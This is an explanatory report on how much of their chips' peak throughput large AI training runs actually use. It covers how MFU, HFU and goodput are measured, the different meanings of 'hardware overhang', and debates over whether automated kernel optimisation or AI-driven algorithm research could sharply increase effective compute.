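# Unused computing power in large AI training runs: how much is lost, and whether automated optimisation could recover it

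## What utilisation and hardware overhang mean

Developers train large AI models on clusters of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA; Google's equivalent is the tensor processing unit (TPU). An accelerator's maker publishes the maximum number of operations it can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that a training run achieves, mostly between about a fifth and a little over half in publicly reported runs. The shortfall interests people who forecast AI progress because better software might let developers get more computing power from chips they already have. If AI systems could write that software, the gain might come quickly. Forecasters discuss such possibilities under the name "hardware overhang", a term with several meanings, some of which have little to do with utilisation.

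### How a training run uses its chips

A language model is a long chain of matrix multiplications, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the matrices. Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of tokens through the model's layers and compute a probability for every possible next token. A loss function scores those probabilities against the actual text. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradients, which are derivatives that show how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. An optimiser uses the gradients to adjust every parameter slightly, and the next step begins with new text.

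Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a 2026 paper by the NVIDIA engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, cites earlier work that puts the share at 99.8% in a layer of a transformer, the design behind most large language models. NVIDIA's chips have dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores. The H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, has 132 processing blocks. Each can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle at 16-bit precision on its Tensor Cores, compared with 256 at 32-bit precision on its general-purpose cores. The other steps in a layer, such as normalisation, add hardly any arithmetic but still take time, because the chip has to fetch their inputs from memory and write the results back.

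A kernel is a small low-level program that carries out one such operation. A training step launches a long series of kernels. A fused kernel does several operations in a row on data the chip has loaded once, so the chip accesses memory less often.

No single chip could train a large model in reasonable time, so many chips divide the work and exchange results. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways to do this. With data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and handles its own part of the batch, and the GPUs synchronise their gradients before each update. A model too big for one chip's memory must itself be split. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips, while pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers, and each group passes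 its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. At the start and end of a batch, some groups have nothing to work on, and this idle time is called the pipeline bubble. Large runs often combine all three methods, and every exchange can leave Tensor Cores idle unless the software overlaps it with computation.

### Peak throughput and number formats

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion per second. A chip's peak throughput is its number of processing blocks times the operations each can do per clock cycle times the highest clock speed. For the H100 at 16 bits, that is 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion, or 989 TFLOP/s.

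This calculation from specifications assumes a clock speed that a chip may not hold under load. Pedersen and colleagues sampled the clock of an H100 as it continuously multiplied large matrices and found an average of 1,352 MHz instead of 1,830. The chip slows itself to stay within its power and heat limits. At that speed, it would reach about 74% of its rated throughput (1,352 divided by 1,830) even with its Tensor Cores busy in every cycle.

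The peak also depends on the number format. BF16 stores a number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less memory traffic, so the same chip can do more operations per second. The H100's peak is 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,978 in FP8. Developers can therefore speed up training by lowering precision, as long as the coarser rounding does not harm the model. The actual speedup is somewhat smaller than the ratio of the peaks. In tests on large matrices with the newer GB200 chip, FP8 multiplications ran about 1.8 times as fast as BF16 ones.

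A utilisation figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which number formats its peak assumes. Pedersen and colleagues monitored a training run on 6,144 GB200 chips that mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats. When its operators switched to BF16 alone for debugging, throughput stayed roughly the same but reported utilisation rose, because the BF16 peak in the denominator is lower. For runs that mix formats, they use a weighted peak, which is the harmonic mean of the formats' peaks weighted by each format's share of the operations. An H100 doing half its FLOPs in BF16 and half in FP8 has a weighted peak of about 1,319 TFLOP/s. The choice of peak matters for DeepSeek-V3, because its developer trained it partly in FP8.

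### Model FLOPs utilisation

Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, compares the arithmetic that training logically requires with the peak:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Google researchers popularised the measure in 2022 in their paper on the language model PaLM. The numerator depends on the model and the speed of training, and excludes any extra work that a particular implementation does.

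Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, a rule that goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, derives the rule by counting the operations for a single weight in a matrix. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass computes two gradients, each of which also takes a multiplication and an addition. The chip multiplies the incoming error signal by the input to get the weight's gradient, and by the weight to get the input's gradient. The input is not a parameter, but the layers before it need its gradient to compute their own, as JAX's tutorial *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains. The total is 6 FLOPs per weight per token.

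*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) adds up every matrix multiplication in a transformer layer of width h and gets 72h² FLOPs per token, excluding the part of attention that depends on sequence length. Such a layer has 12h² parameters, so this count also gives 6 FLOPs per parameter per token.

Attention is the step that relates each token to others in the same sequence. Part of it multiplies activations by activations, and the rule of six misses this part because it involves no parameters. Hagemann and colleagues add 12 × layers × width × sequence length to account for it. The *CWM* derivation halves this term because a token in a language model attends only to earlier ones, which makes half of the comparisons unnecessary. With the halved term, attention makes up less than half of the total as long as the sequence is shorter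 than twelve times the model's width. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) omits the term because it came to about 2% of the model's FLOPs.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only these active parameters count. The *Beam* calculation also excludes the input embedding, a table where the chip looks up each token's starting values without multiplying anything. Practice varies on this, and Hagemann and colleagues concede that their models' large vocabulary may make their MFU figures somewhat optimistic.

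In a hypothetical run, a thousand chips, each with a BF16 peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s, train a model with 20 billion active parameters at 3 million tokens per second. Each token needs 6 × 20 billion = 120 billion FLOPs, so the training uses 3 million × 120 billion FLOPs per second, or 360,000 TFLOP/s. The chips' combined peak is 1,000,000 TFLOP/s, so the MFU is 36%. Training on 2 trillion tokens would take 7.7 days at this rate and 2.8 days at the peak.

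Now suppose that the model has 44 layers, a width of 6,144 and sequences of 4,096 tokens. Without any change in the run, the percentage depends on the analyst's conventions:

| FLOPs that the analyst counts | FLOPs per token | Peak per chip (TFLOP/s) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 120 billion | 1,000 (BF16) | 36% |
| Parameters and halved attention term | 127 billion | 1,000 (BF16) | 38% |
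| Parameters and full attention term | 133 billion | 1,000 (BF16) | 40% |
| Parameters only | 120 billion | 2,000 (FP8) | 18% |

Tokens per second also depends on the period measured, since an average that includes the slow warm-up after restarts is lower than one from steady running. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and serve language models, calculates MFU on GPUs over the whole duration of a step. On TPUs it counts only the time when the chips are executing the operations that carry the model's arithmetic, which leaves out idle time. Its finding that TPUs reached a higher MFU than GPUs on all five workloads compared therefore deserves some suspicion.

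### Hardware FLOPs utilisation and the monitoring panel

The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and storing all of them can take more memory than the chips have. Engineers often discard most of them and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. Korthikanti and colleagues found that full recomputation made training steps take 30–40% longer. Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU), unlike MFU, counts the repeated operations. If the chips in the invented run repeat the whole forward pass, they do 8 FLOPs per parameter instead of 6, so HFU is 48% while MFU stays at 36%.

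HFU can make a slow run look efficient, so MFU is the better measure of how quickly training advances. Korthikanti and colleagues trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 NVIDIA A100 chips at an MFU of 42.1% with full recomputation. Avoiding most of the recomputation raised MFU to 54.2% and made training 29% faster. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, which adds a third to the arithmetic, so the slower run had an HFU of roughly 56%, about the same as the faster one.

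People in the field sometimes confuse MFU with HFU. Pedersen and colleagues describe a model whose training software reported an MFU of 26%. They treat the formula's omission of recomputation as an error, and correcting for it raised the figure to 33%. By the usual definitions, though, 26% was the correct MFU and 33% is an HFU.

The "GPU utilisation" on a monitoring panel is a different measure. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time, over the last second or less, in which at least one kernel was running on the chip. A kernel that spends most of its time waiting for memory counts in full. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, compared this reading with MFU in almost 3,000 short training runs, each on a single chip. With one sequence at a time, MFU was about 1%, while the panel showed 40–55% on NVIDIA's chips and 100%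 on an AMD chip. With 128 sequences at a time, MFU rose to 28–44%, NVIDIA's panel reading levelled off near 90%, and AMD's stayed at 100%. The models were small and the faster attention kernels were switched off, so the percentages are no guide to large runs, but they show that a panel can read near 100% at almost any MFU.

Hardware counters give a better check because they don't rely on a formula for the model's FLOPs, which is easiest to get wrong for new designs. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are busy by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. The result includes repeated work, so it is closer to HFU than to MFU. One job training a mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the best in NVIDIA's fleet, but the counters gave 25.58%. The training software had calculated FLOPs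 as if the model's experts worked on vectors of 2,048 numbers, when a compression step had cut these to 512. With the correct count, the MFU was 18.45%.

### Hardware overhang

The older sense of "hardware overhang" concerns running AI systems more than training them. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. Once one such system exists, there could immediately be many, because its owners need only copy it onto existing machines. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems remain rare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) when discussing how abruptly the world would change once AI had reached the human level.

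In debates about pausing AI development, "hardware overhang" has also come to mean the gap between the largest training run developers have done and the largest they could do at short notice. A moratorium on large training runs would not by itself stop chip production. When it ended, developers could train on many more chips than before, and capabilities might jump instead of climbing steadily. Critics of a pause use this as an argument against it.

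*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how badly these meanings get mixed up. Its author asked some friends what "hardware overhang" means and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this concept useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good algorithms, so the claim is meaningless unless the level of the algorithms is specified. It prefers a definition close to the one in the pause debate, that there is an overhang to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. Readers did not agree on this definition. One objected that it has little to do with the speed of change after human-level AI, which had been Bostrom's concern, and proposed separate terms for the overhang before and after that point. The same reader then had to rewrite the second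 definition, which had started as a gap in computing power and ended as a gap in intelligence. Another reader listed seven different things they use the term for. The post recommends avoiding the term or defining it every time.

In discussions of utilisation, hardware overhang has a narrower meaning. It is computing power that somebody has already paid for and that a software advance could suddenly put to fuller use. Suppose that a developer already trains on every chip it can get, at an MFU of 36%. There is little overhang in the pause debate's sense, because there are no further chips to add, but there may be a lot in the narrower sense. The amount depends on the software-efficiency gap, which is the part of the shortfall that better software could close on the same chips. The MFU sets only an upper limit on this gap. A run at 36% could go at most 2.8 times as fast in the same number format,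 and the H100's clock speed under load suggests that software could not achieve all of that speedup.

### Slow execution and wasteful algorithms

The LessWrong wiki gives another definition of "computing overhang", as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example comes from a 2010 report by a council of advisers to the US president. Between 1988 and 2003, solving a benchmark production-planning problem became 43 million times faster. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

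That larger factor came from new algorithms that reached the answer with far fewer operations, not from higher utilisation. A chip can be fully busy with operations that a better method would not need. Ding and colleagues call the computation that has to happen the workload, and the hardware and software that carry it out the infrastructure. MFU measures how fast the infrastructure executes a given workload, not whether the workload was larger than necessary, say because a smaller model or less text would have given equally good results.

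MFU can fall even when training gets faster. Suppose the developers of the invented model find an equally good design with 10 billion active parameters, which the same thousand chips train at 5 million tokens per second. Each token now needs half the arithmetic, but speed has risen by only two thirds, so MFU drops from 36% to 30%, even though training on 2 trillion tokens takes 4.6 days instead of 7.7. A team can also raise its MFU by choosing a model that suits the chips well but learns poorly. It is therefore safest to compare MFU between runs of the same model, and an estimate of how much computing power better software could recover also has to hold the model fixed.

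## Three views of what the unused compute means

The gap between a training run's MFU and 100% could mean three quite different things. It could be a large reserve of computing power that AI systems might suddenly release by writing better low-level code. It could be worth little in practice, because new chips and larger clusters keep undoing the work that raises utilisation. Or it could be a distraction, because faster kernels add little and better training algorithms could add far more. On this third view, the AI systems that tune kernels will improve the algorithms next. Some writers hold parts of more than one view.

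### A reserve in chips that developers already own

Nobody seems to have published the full argument from DeepSeek-V3's utilisation to a sudden jump in capabilities. ezyang, in *DeepSeek-V3*, treats the model's performance as an engineering exercise and works through the analyses a team would want before training such a model on many GPUs. The closest link to capabilities is a remark in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR writes that optimised kernels let companies train larger and more capable models with the compute they have, and cites DeepSeek-V3 as a recent demonstration.

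A developer pays for its chips whether or not their Tensor Cores are busy, so extra throughput from better software needs no new hardware. The improvement can also come quickly. Andrew Trask points out in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that a new generation of GPUs takes months to affect training, because cloud providers have to buy and install it. A developer can install a software update the day after somebody invents it. One better kernel could speed up every chip of the same type in a developer's fleet.

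Kernel writing also suits automated search unusually well. A program can test a new kernel by comparing its outputs with those of a slower reference version and timing both. METR's agent worked this way. It made eight attempts in parallel, and whenever one finished, it started another from the reference code or from an earlier attempt, which it picked according to speed. Nobody has to judge the intermediate steps, so a developer can extend the search by paying for more attempts. By contrast, a researcher testing whether a new model design is better may have to train several models and then argue about the results.

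Human experts are scarce and expensive. According to METR, kernel engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, which pays off only for code that will run for a long time. METR has since tried to estimate the cost of optimisation work more generally, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. METR (2026) estimates, very roughly, that each further 1% of improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. It wants to use such estimates to find an AI agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. If developers leave chips underused because experts cost too much, more of the unused compute becomes worth recovering as that horizon rises.

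Wages can't be the whole explanation. On a training run that costs $100 million, a 1% speedup saves about $1 million, which is 400 times METR's figure. Tuning a large cluster must cost far more than tuning a small model, but a developer should still want to pay for a lot of it. METR guessed in 2025 that leading developers already spend about five engineer-years optimising inference (the running of a finished model) for each new model architecture. If labour is what holds large runs back, developers must be short of people and time more than money.

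Time could be the constraint, as Trask's explanation of why AI laboratories tolerate waste illustrates. He imagines a laboratory that can train a model in three months for $100 million or in eight months for $10 million. It spends the $100 million because the best researchers want to work on the leading model, investors want to be seen backing it, and users can easily switch to it. The choice is less clear for utilisation, because higher throughput itself saves time. Suppose that more tuning could raise the MFU of a three-month run from 36% to 45%. The run would then take 2.4 months, about 18 days less. If the tuning delayed the start by a month, the laboratory would finish sooner by starting at once with the slower code. If an AI system could do the same tuning over a weekend, the laboratory would finish sooner by tuning first. On this account, published utilisation figures reflect how much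 tuning developers did in a hurry, and the hardware may allow much higher utilisation.

Only this part of Trask's essay applies to utilisation. The waste he describes comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, models much larger than their knowledge requires, and retraining from scratch. MFU counts all of that arithmetic as useful. He writes of an "insane amount of compute overhang" that a single software release could end, meaning that better algorithms would make many chips unnecessary. This differs from the gain from better kernels, which would only keep the chips busier.

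The step from a reserve to a sudden jump is the weakest in the argument. Faster kernels may take a day to install, but producing a more capable model still requires a training run. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, puts the time to train a leading model at about three months. A sudden jump would also require the automated optimisers to become good all at once. If each generation of AI systems recovers a few per cent more than the last, developers will use up the reserve gradually, without a jump. Some of this may already be happening. Trask thinks laboratories have begun to care more about efficiency than about scale, and cites GPT-5, which he says used less compute than GPT-4.5, as a sign of this.

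### A bounded gain, mostly spent on standing still

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) gives the fullest argument for expecting little gain. He mainly disputes the idea that the algorithms behind language models have been improving exponentially. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that such figures mix several things, including what he calls "optimizations", which is work specific to particular chips and training setups, such as splitting a model across GPUs, writing fused kernels and lowering numerical precision. He warns that his numbers are guesses, because he has no experience of training language models and wrote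 the post quickly.

Optimisations in this sense always have a ceiling. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and a stored number can't take up less than one bit. A developer that starts with careless code may gain a lot at first, but it can't expect to keep gaining another 10× every two years.

Byrnes also thinks that most optimisation work only keeps utilisation from falling. As chips get faster and developers divide models among more of them, code that kept the old cluster busy leaves the new one partly idle. He compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. An outsider who saw a company train bigger models at the same utilisation as last year would credit all the progress to hardware, even though the company's engineers had been optimising all year.

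This makes it easy to count gains twice. In one of Byrnes's examples, Anthropic trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. The larger cluster has new communication problems, so utilisation drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. They can fairly claim a 1.5× improvement. But an analyst who multiplies that 1.5× by the growth in Anthropic's chips overstates the total gain, because utilisation has only returned to its earlier level. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate contains a good deal of this double counting. Similarly, a speedup that a developer reports for its own training code may be real and still leave utilisation where it was a year earlier.

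When the hardware and the training setup stay the same, Byrnes allows for larger gains. He guesses that optimisation could make an early, slapdash implementation 20 times as fast, and that many months later, after engineers had made the easy improvements, it could still make the code perhaps 3 times as fast. For example, he says FlashAttention, a fused kernel for the attention step, apparently made some training setups three times as fast. He also says the NanoGPT speedrun got 9% faster in 2024 just from a newer version of PyTorch, the software library it runs on.

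These guesses are too large to be about utilisation alone. If the number format stays the same, a run can become 20 times as fast only if it starts at or below 5% of peak, and three times as fast only if it starts at or below 33%. Byrnes's category also includes lower precision, which raises the peak, and speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation but not ordinary training.

The first version of his post said "up to 20x" with a less clear baseline, and a commenter replied that the right figure was about 2×. The commenter listed well-documented training runs from 2019 to 2025, all with utilisation between 30% and 55%, and argued that most optimisation at scale is "treading water" against communication overhead. The commenter added that FlashAttention speeds up only the attention step, and that many other optimisations help only when running a model, not when training it. Another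 commenter doubted even a 10× gain, because the parts of a transformer other than attention are large matrix multiplications that already run fairly efficiently. The first commenter said that Claude wrote most of the reply, with many human corrections, so readers may want to check the list against the original reports.

Byrnes accepted that utilisation had stayed roughly constant and rewrote the passage around the Red Queen comparison. He kept the 20× figure, but only for a fixed setup with a careless start, and added the 3× figure for later on. He and the commenter were partly answering different questions, because the commenter compared runs on each period's own hardware, while Byrnes asked how much faster a single setup could get. Neither figure measures what an automated optimiser could add to a run that good engineers have already tuned. Byrnes's 3× comes closest, but it is a guess,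 and a run that starts at 36% utilisation doesn't have room for a 3× speedup without a change of number format.

Flat utilisation also doesn't prove that developers are close to a ceiling. They might stop at about the same point every time because they are always in a hurry, as the argument from racing laboratories would predict. An automated optimiser could then move the stopping point, though the benefit would still be limited. Suppose a new cluster starts at 20% utilisation and engineers raise it steadily to 40% over six months, for an average of 30%. An AI system that reached 40% in the first few days would give the developer about a third more training over those six months. It would have to repeat the work on the next generation of chips, and its advantage over human engineers would again be about a third, without compounding.

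As a sanity check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold reduction over seven years might come from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), better data (8×) and optimisations (2.5×, the smallest factor). He chose these numbers to multiply to the right total, so they show only that his account is possible.

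Byrnes doubts that the present kind of AI has a large reserve of optimisations left, but he still expects an entirely new paradigm to bring a sudden rise to superintelligence. He cares about the history of language models because of an older dispute. One school, which he associates with the researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people working on a machine-learning problem quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other holds that thousands of person-years of improvements remain to be found, worth orders of magnitude in total. Byrnes leans towards the first school, except in the case of entirely new paradigms.

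### Small gains from kernels, large ones from algorithms

Forethought is much closer to the second school. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and the better software produces more capable systems that improve it further. Software here covers training algorithms, synthetic data, refinements after the main training run and anything else that doesn't add computing power. The paper's central example is the full automation of research and engineering at a leading AI developer, where writing kernels would be one task among many.

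Forethought measures possible gains in effective compute, meaning physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better software, and counts them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Raising a run from 36% utilisation to 100% would add less than half an order of magnitude. The essay's summary says that software could add about 13 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits, though its main text gives about 12. Forethought's companion piece *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, also gives about 12.

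The estimate starts from the human brain, which uses roughly 10²⁴ FLOPs to learn up to the age of about 30, if it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ per second for a billion seconds. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, then hypothetical, would take 10²⁹ FLOPs, by supposing that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, people would learn about five orders of magnitude more efficiently than the model. Better data and better learning algorithms could improve on human learning, and Forethought allows another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for that, which makes 9 to 15 in total, with a midpoint of 12.

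The 4 to 10 come from the paper that sets out the reasoning in most detail, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They went through the ways in which an artificial learner could beat a human one and put a range on each:

| Improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a network of the brain's size | 10–100,000× |
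| More time on relevant material | at least 3–10× |
| Better-quality material | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3–10× |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Coordination without the limits of language | 3–10× |

Multiplying these together gives about 4 orders of magnitude at the low end and 14 at the high end. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected some double counting, so they cut it to 10. They also used a smaller starting gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, because they assumed that the first AI able to automate AI research would take about 10²⁸ FLOPs to train. Their total is therefore 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

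The result depends heavily on two inputs. The first is how much compute the future model is assumed to need. A forecaster who expects a wasteful first system starts with a larger gap and so finds more room for improvement. The second is the claim that the brain sees too little data for its size, which accounts for up to five of the 14 orders of magnitude. That claim applies the Chinchilla scaling rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of text per parameter, to a brain with some 10¹⁴ synapses that takes in one "data point" per second. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best ratio for a brain might be completely different.

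The main objection is that little evidence supports the ranges. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3–30× and not 300× or 3 million. Davidson replied that this item stands for all other possible improvements and is "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people about how AI might outdo the brain, asked them to guess the gains, and had others review the results. The commenter feared the paper's equations and simulations would make readers overestimate the evidence behind it, and Davidson added stronger warnings. He still thought some items, such as the brain's shortage of data, had a visible basis, and that the paper as a whole contained real evidence.

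If nothing rules out 3 million, though, the true limit could be far higher than Forethought says, and Davidson agreed that his range should have been wider. Trask's estimate has similar problems. He thinks AI could do the same work with between 140,000 and 5.5 billion times less compute (5 to 10 orders of magnitude). Much of that comes from an analogy with libraries, where a reader can go straight to the right book without reading all the others, and he admits that the numbers are crude. Both estimates make it plausible that present algorithms are far from optimal, but they don't establish how far.

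History is a better reason for doubt. Davidson and Houlden note that their gains would be much bigger than any on record, citing Epoch AI, which found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 improved by two orders of magnitude over three years and found no examples of much larger gains. They also cite the economic forecasters Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a burst of software progress could last beyond one order of magnitude. Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning algorithm have probably brought less than a 10× gain since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and a correction to how developers balanced model size and data. He raised this guess from 3–5× in the first version of his post after a commenter listed many newer techniques he had left out, but even 10× is only one order of magnitude, far short of 12.

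Forethought's figure is also a limit, not a forecast. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software progress is rapid at first but slows after about three orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden expect improvements to get harder to find, and point out that weaker AI systems may make the easy ones before full automation arrives.

Success at tuning kernels is also only modest evidence that the same systems will find better algorithms. Developers can judge a kernel with a quick test, but to learn whether a new training method works at scale they have to train models with it, and that takes chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that the compute for such experiments stays constant while the supply of AI researchers grows, and they treat labour and experiments as equally important to software progress. Faster kernels could still help indirectly, by letting developers run more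 experiments on the same chips.

### Four questions that divide the views

Most of the disagreement is about four questions. One is how large the gap is. If well-run training already reaches 50% of a fair peak, even perfect software could only double its speed, which would greatly weaken the case that idle chips hold a large reserve of computing power. At 20%, a fivefold gain might be possible. Estimates of the gap depend partly on the number format and clock speed that an analyst assumes.

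The next question is how much of that gap software can close. Byrnes's Red Queen argument implies that much of the loss comes from communication and other side effects of scale, which will keep coming back. Anyone who believes there is a large reserve of recoverable compute has to show that the losses come from code that experts could have improved with more time.

The results that automated optimisers have achieved so far also matter. A large speedup of a naive kernel is weak evidence that they could improve a training run that specialists have spent years on. A smaller speedup of a whole run at a leading developer would be much stronger evidence.

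A developer that doubles its utilisation moves ahead by a fixed amount and then continues at its old pace, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. Better algorithms could increase the pace, but only if each improvement speeds up the search for the next one by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding it. Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that software progress would accelerate in this way, at least at first.

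## How much throughput large training runs lose

The size of the gap depends on the period and the chips included in the average. A training run's MFU is lower over its whole duration, including crashes, than while everything is working. The average across all of a company's chips can be lower still, because some run hasty experiments or sit idle. Developers who publish a figure mostly report MFU for the time when everything is working.

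### Beam from start to finish

Reflection, a developer of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), pretrained its mixture-of-experts model Beam on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% in steady running. Reflection trained mainly in BF16 and calculated MFU against the BF16 peak, so the figure isn't low because it was divided by the higher FP8 peak.

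The run recovered from 103 interruptions in 21.9 days. The median recovery took about ten minutes to reach the first new step, and the chips then took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their usual speed. MFU averaged 18% over all the steps the run executed, including the slow ones.

This average still excludes the time when no step was running. Reflection tracks that with goodput, the share of a run's total duration spent on steps that contributed to the final model. Waiting for a restart and repeating work lost in a crash both lower goodput. Beam's goodput was 77%. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a paper on choosing mixture-of-experts designs, divides a run's model FLOPs by the product of MFU and goodput to calculate how much peak computing power the developer had to reserve. For Beam, that product is 18% × 77%, or about 14%.

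The run's totals give nearly the same figure. Training Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, at 6 × 23.4 billion FLOPs per token, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Running at peak for 21.9 days, the chips could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The training therefore used 13% of peak capacity, or 14% after subtracting 1.7 days in which Reflection used the cluster for other purposes.

21%, 18% and 14% are all fair figures for this run, depending on the question. For a forecaster interested in kernels, 21% is the relevant one, because a faster kernel doesn't help while a broken machine is holding up the cluster. Reliability work can recover some of the time lost to such failures. After a round of infrastructure fixes, goodput over the last fifth of Beam's steps was 92%.

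Reflection also reports MFU for midtraining, a shorter stage in which it taught Beam to handle long documents. The median was 13.7% with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with sequences of up to 512,000. The real drop was probably smaller, because Reflection's FLOP count leaves out attention. This omission made little difference in pretraining, but attention's share of the arithmetic grows with sequence length, so at 512,000 tokens the chips may have done a good deal of necessary work that wasn't counted.

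### Reported figures and their denominators

NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports throughput for two well-known open models on several kinds of chip. The figures come from speed tests and show what good software can do under favourable conditions. Engineers had tuned the settings for each chip, and the tests forced the models to spread tokens evenly among their experts, which a real run can't count on.

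In one test, 1,024 H100 chips trained a model of DeepSeek-V3's design, mostly in FP8, at 368 TFLOP/s per chip. That is 37% of the H100's BF16 peak and 19% of its FP8 peak. Neither percentage measures utilisation exactly, because an FP8 run does some of its arithmetic at higher precision. If half the operations were in FP8 and half in BF16, utilisation would be 28%.

The same change can raise or lower utilisation, depending on which peak is used to calculate it. On 256 GB200 chips, switching a model from BF16 to FP8 raised throughput by 22%, from 857 to 1,048 TFLOP/s. Utilisation rose from 34% to 42% if both runs are measured against the BF16 peak, but fell from 34% to 21% if each is measured against the peak for its own format. A developer could honestly report either figure, but 21% is the better starting point for estimating how much faster the chips could run in FP8.

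The table puts the available figures side by side. The percentages for NVIDIA's tests come from dividing its throughput by the chip's rated peak.

| Run or test | Year | Chips | Format | FLOPs counted | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korthikanti and colleagues, 530-billion-parameter dense model | 2022 | 2,240 A100 | 16-bit | Parameters and attention | 54% | – |
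| NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V3 | 2026 | 1,024 H100 | FP8 | Not itemised | 37% | 19% |
| NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V3 | 2026 | 256 GB200 | BF16 | Not itemised | 34% | – |
| NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V3 | 2026 | 256 GB200 | FP8 | Not itemised | 42% | 21% |
| NVIDIA, Qwen3-235B | 2026 | 256 H100 | BF16 | Not itemised | 32% | – |
| NVIDIA, Qwen3-235B | 2026 | 256 GB200 | BF16 | Not itemised | 30% | – |
| NVIDIA, Qwen3-235B | 2026 | 256 GB200 | FP8 | Not itemised | 37% | 18% |
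| *Beam Model Technical Report*, steady running | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | Parameters only | 21% | – |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, all executed steps | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | Parameters only | 18% | – |

All of these are companies' own figures. Independent measurements, such as those by Ding and colleagues at Cornell, come from much smaller systems.

The numerators differ too. Dividing NVIDIA's reported TFLOP/s by its tokens per second shows that it counts about 261 billion FLOPs per token for DeepSeek-V3. The rule of six gives 222 billion for the model's 37 billion active parameters. The difference presumably comes from attention and a module that predicts additional future tokens. By Reflection's narrower count, the result of NVIDIA's BF16 test on GB200 chips would be 29% instead of 34%.

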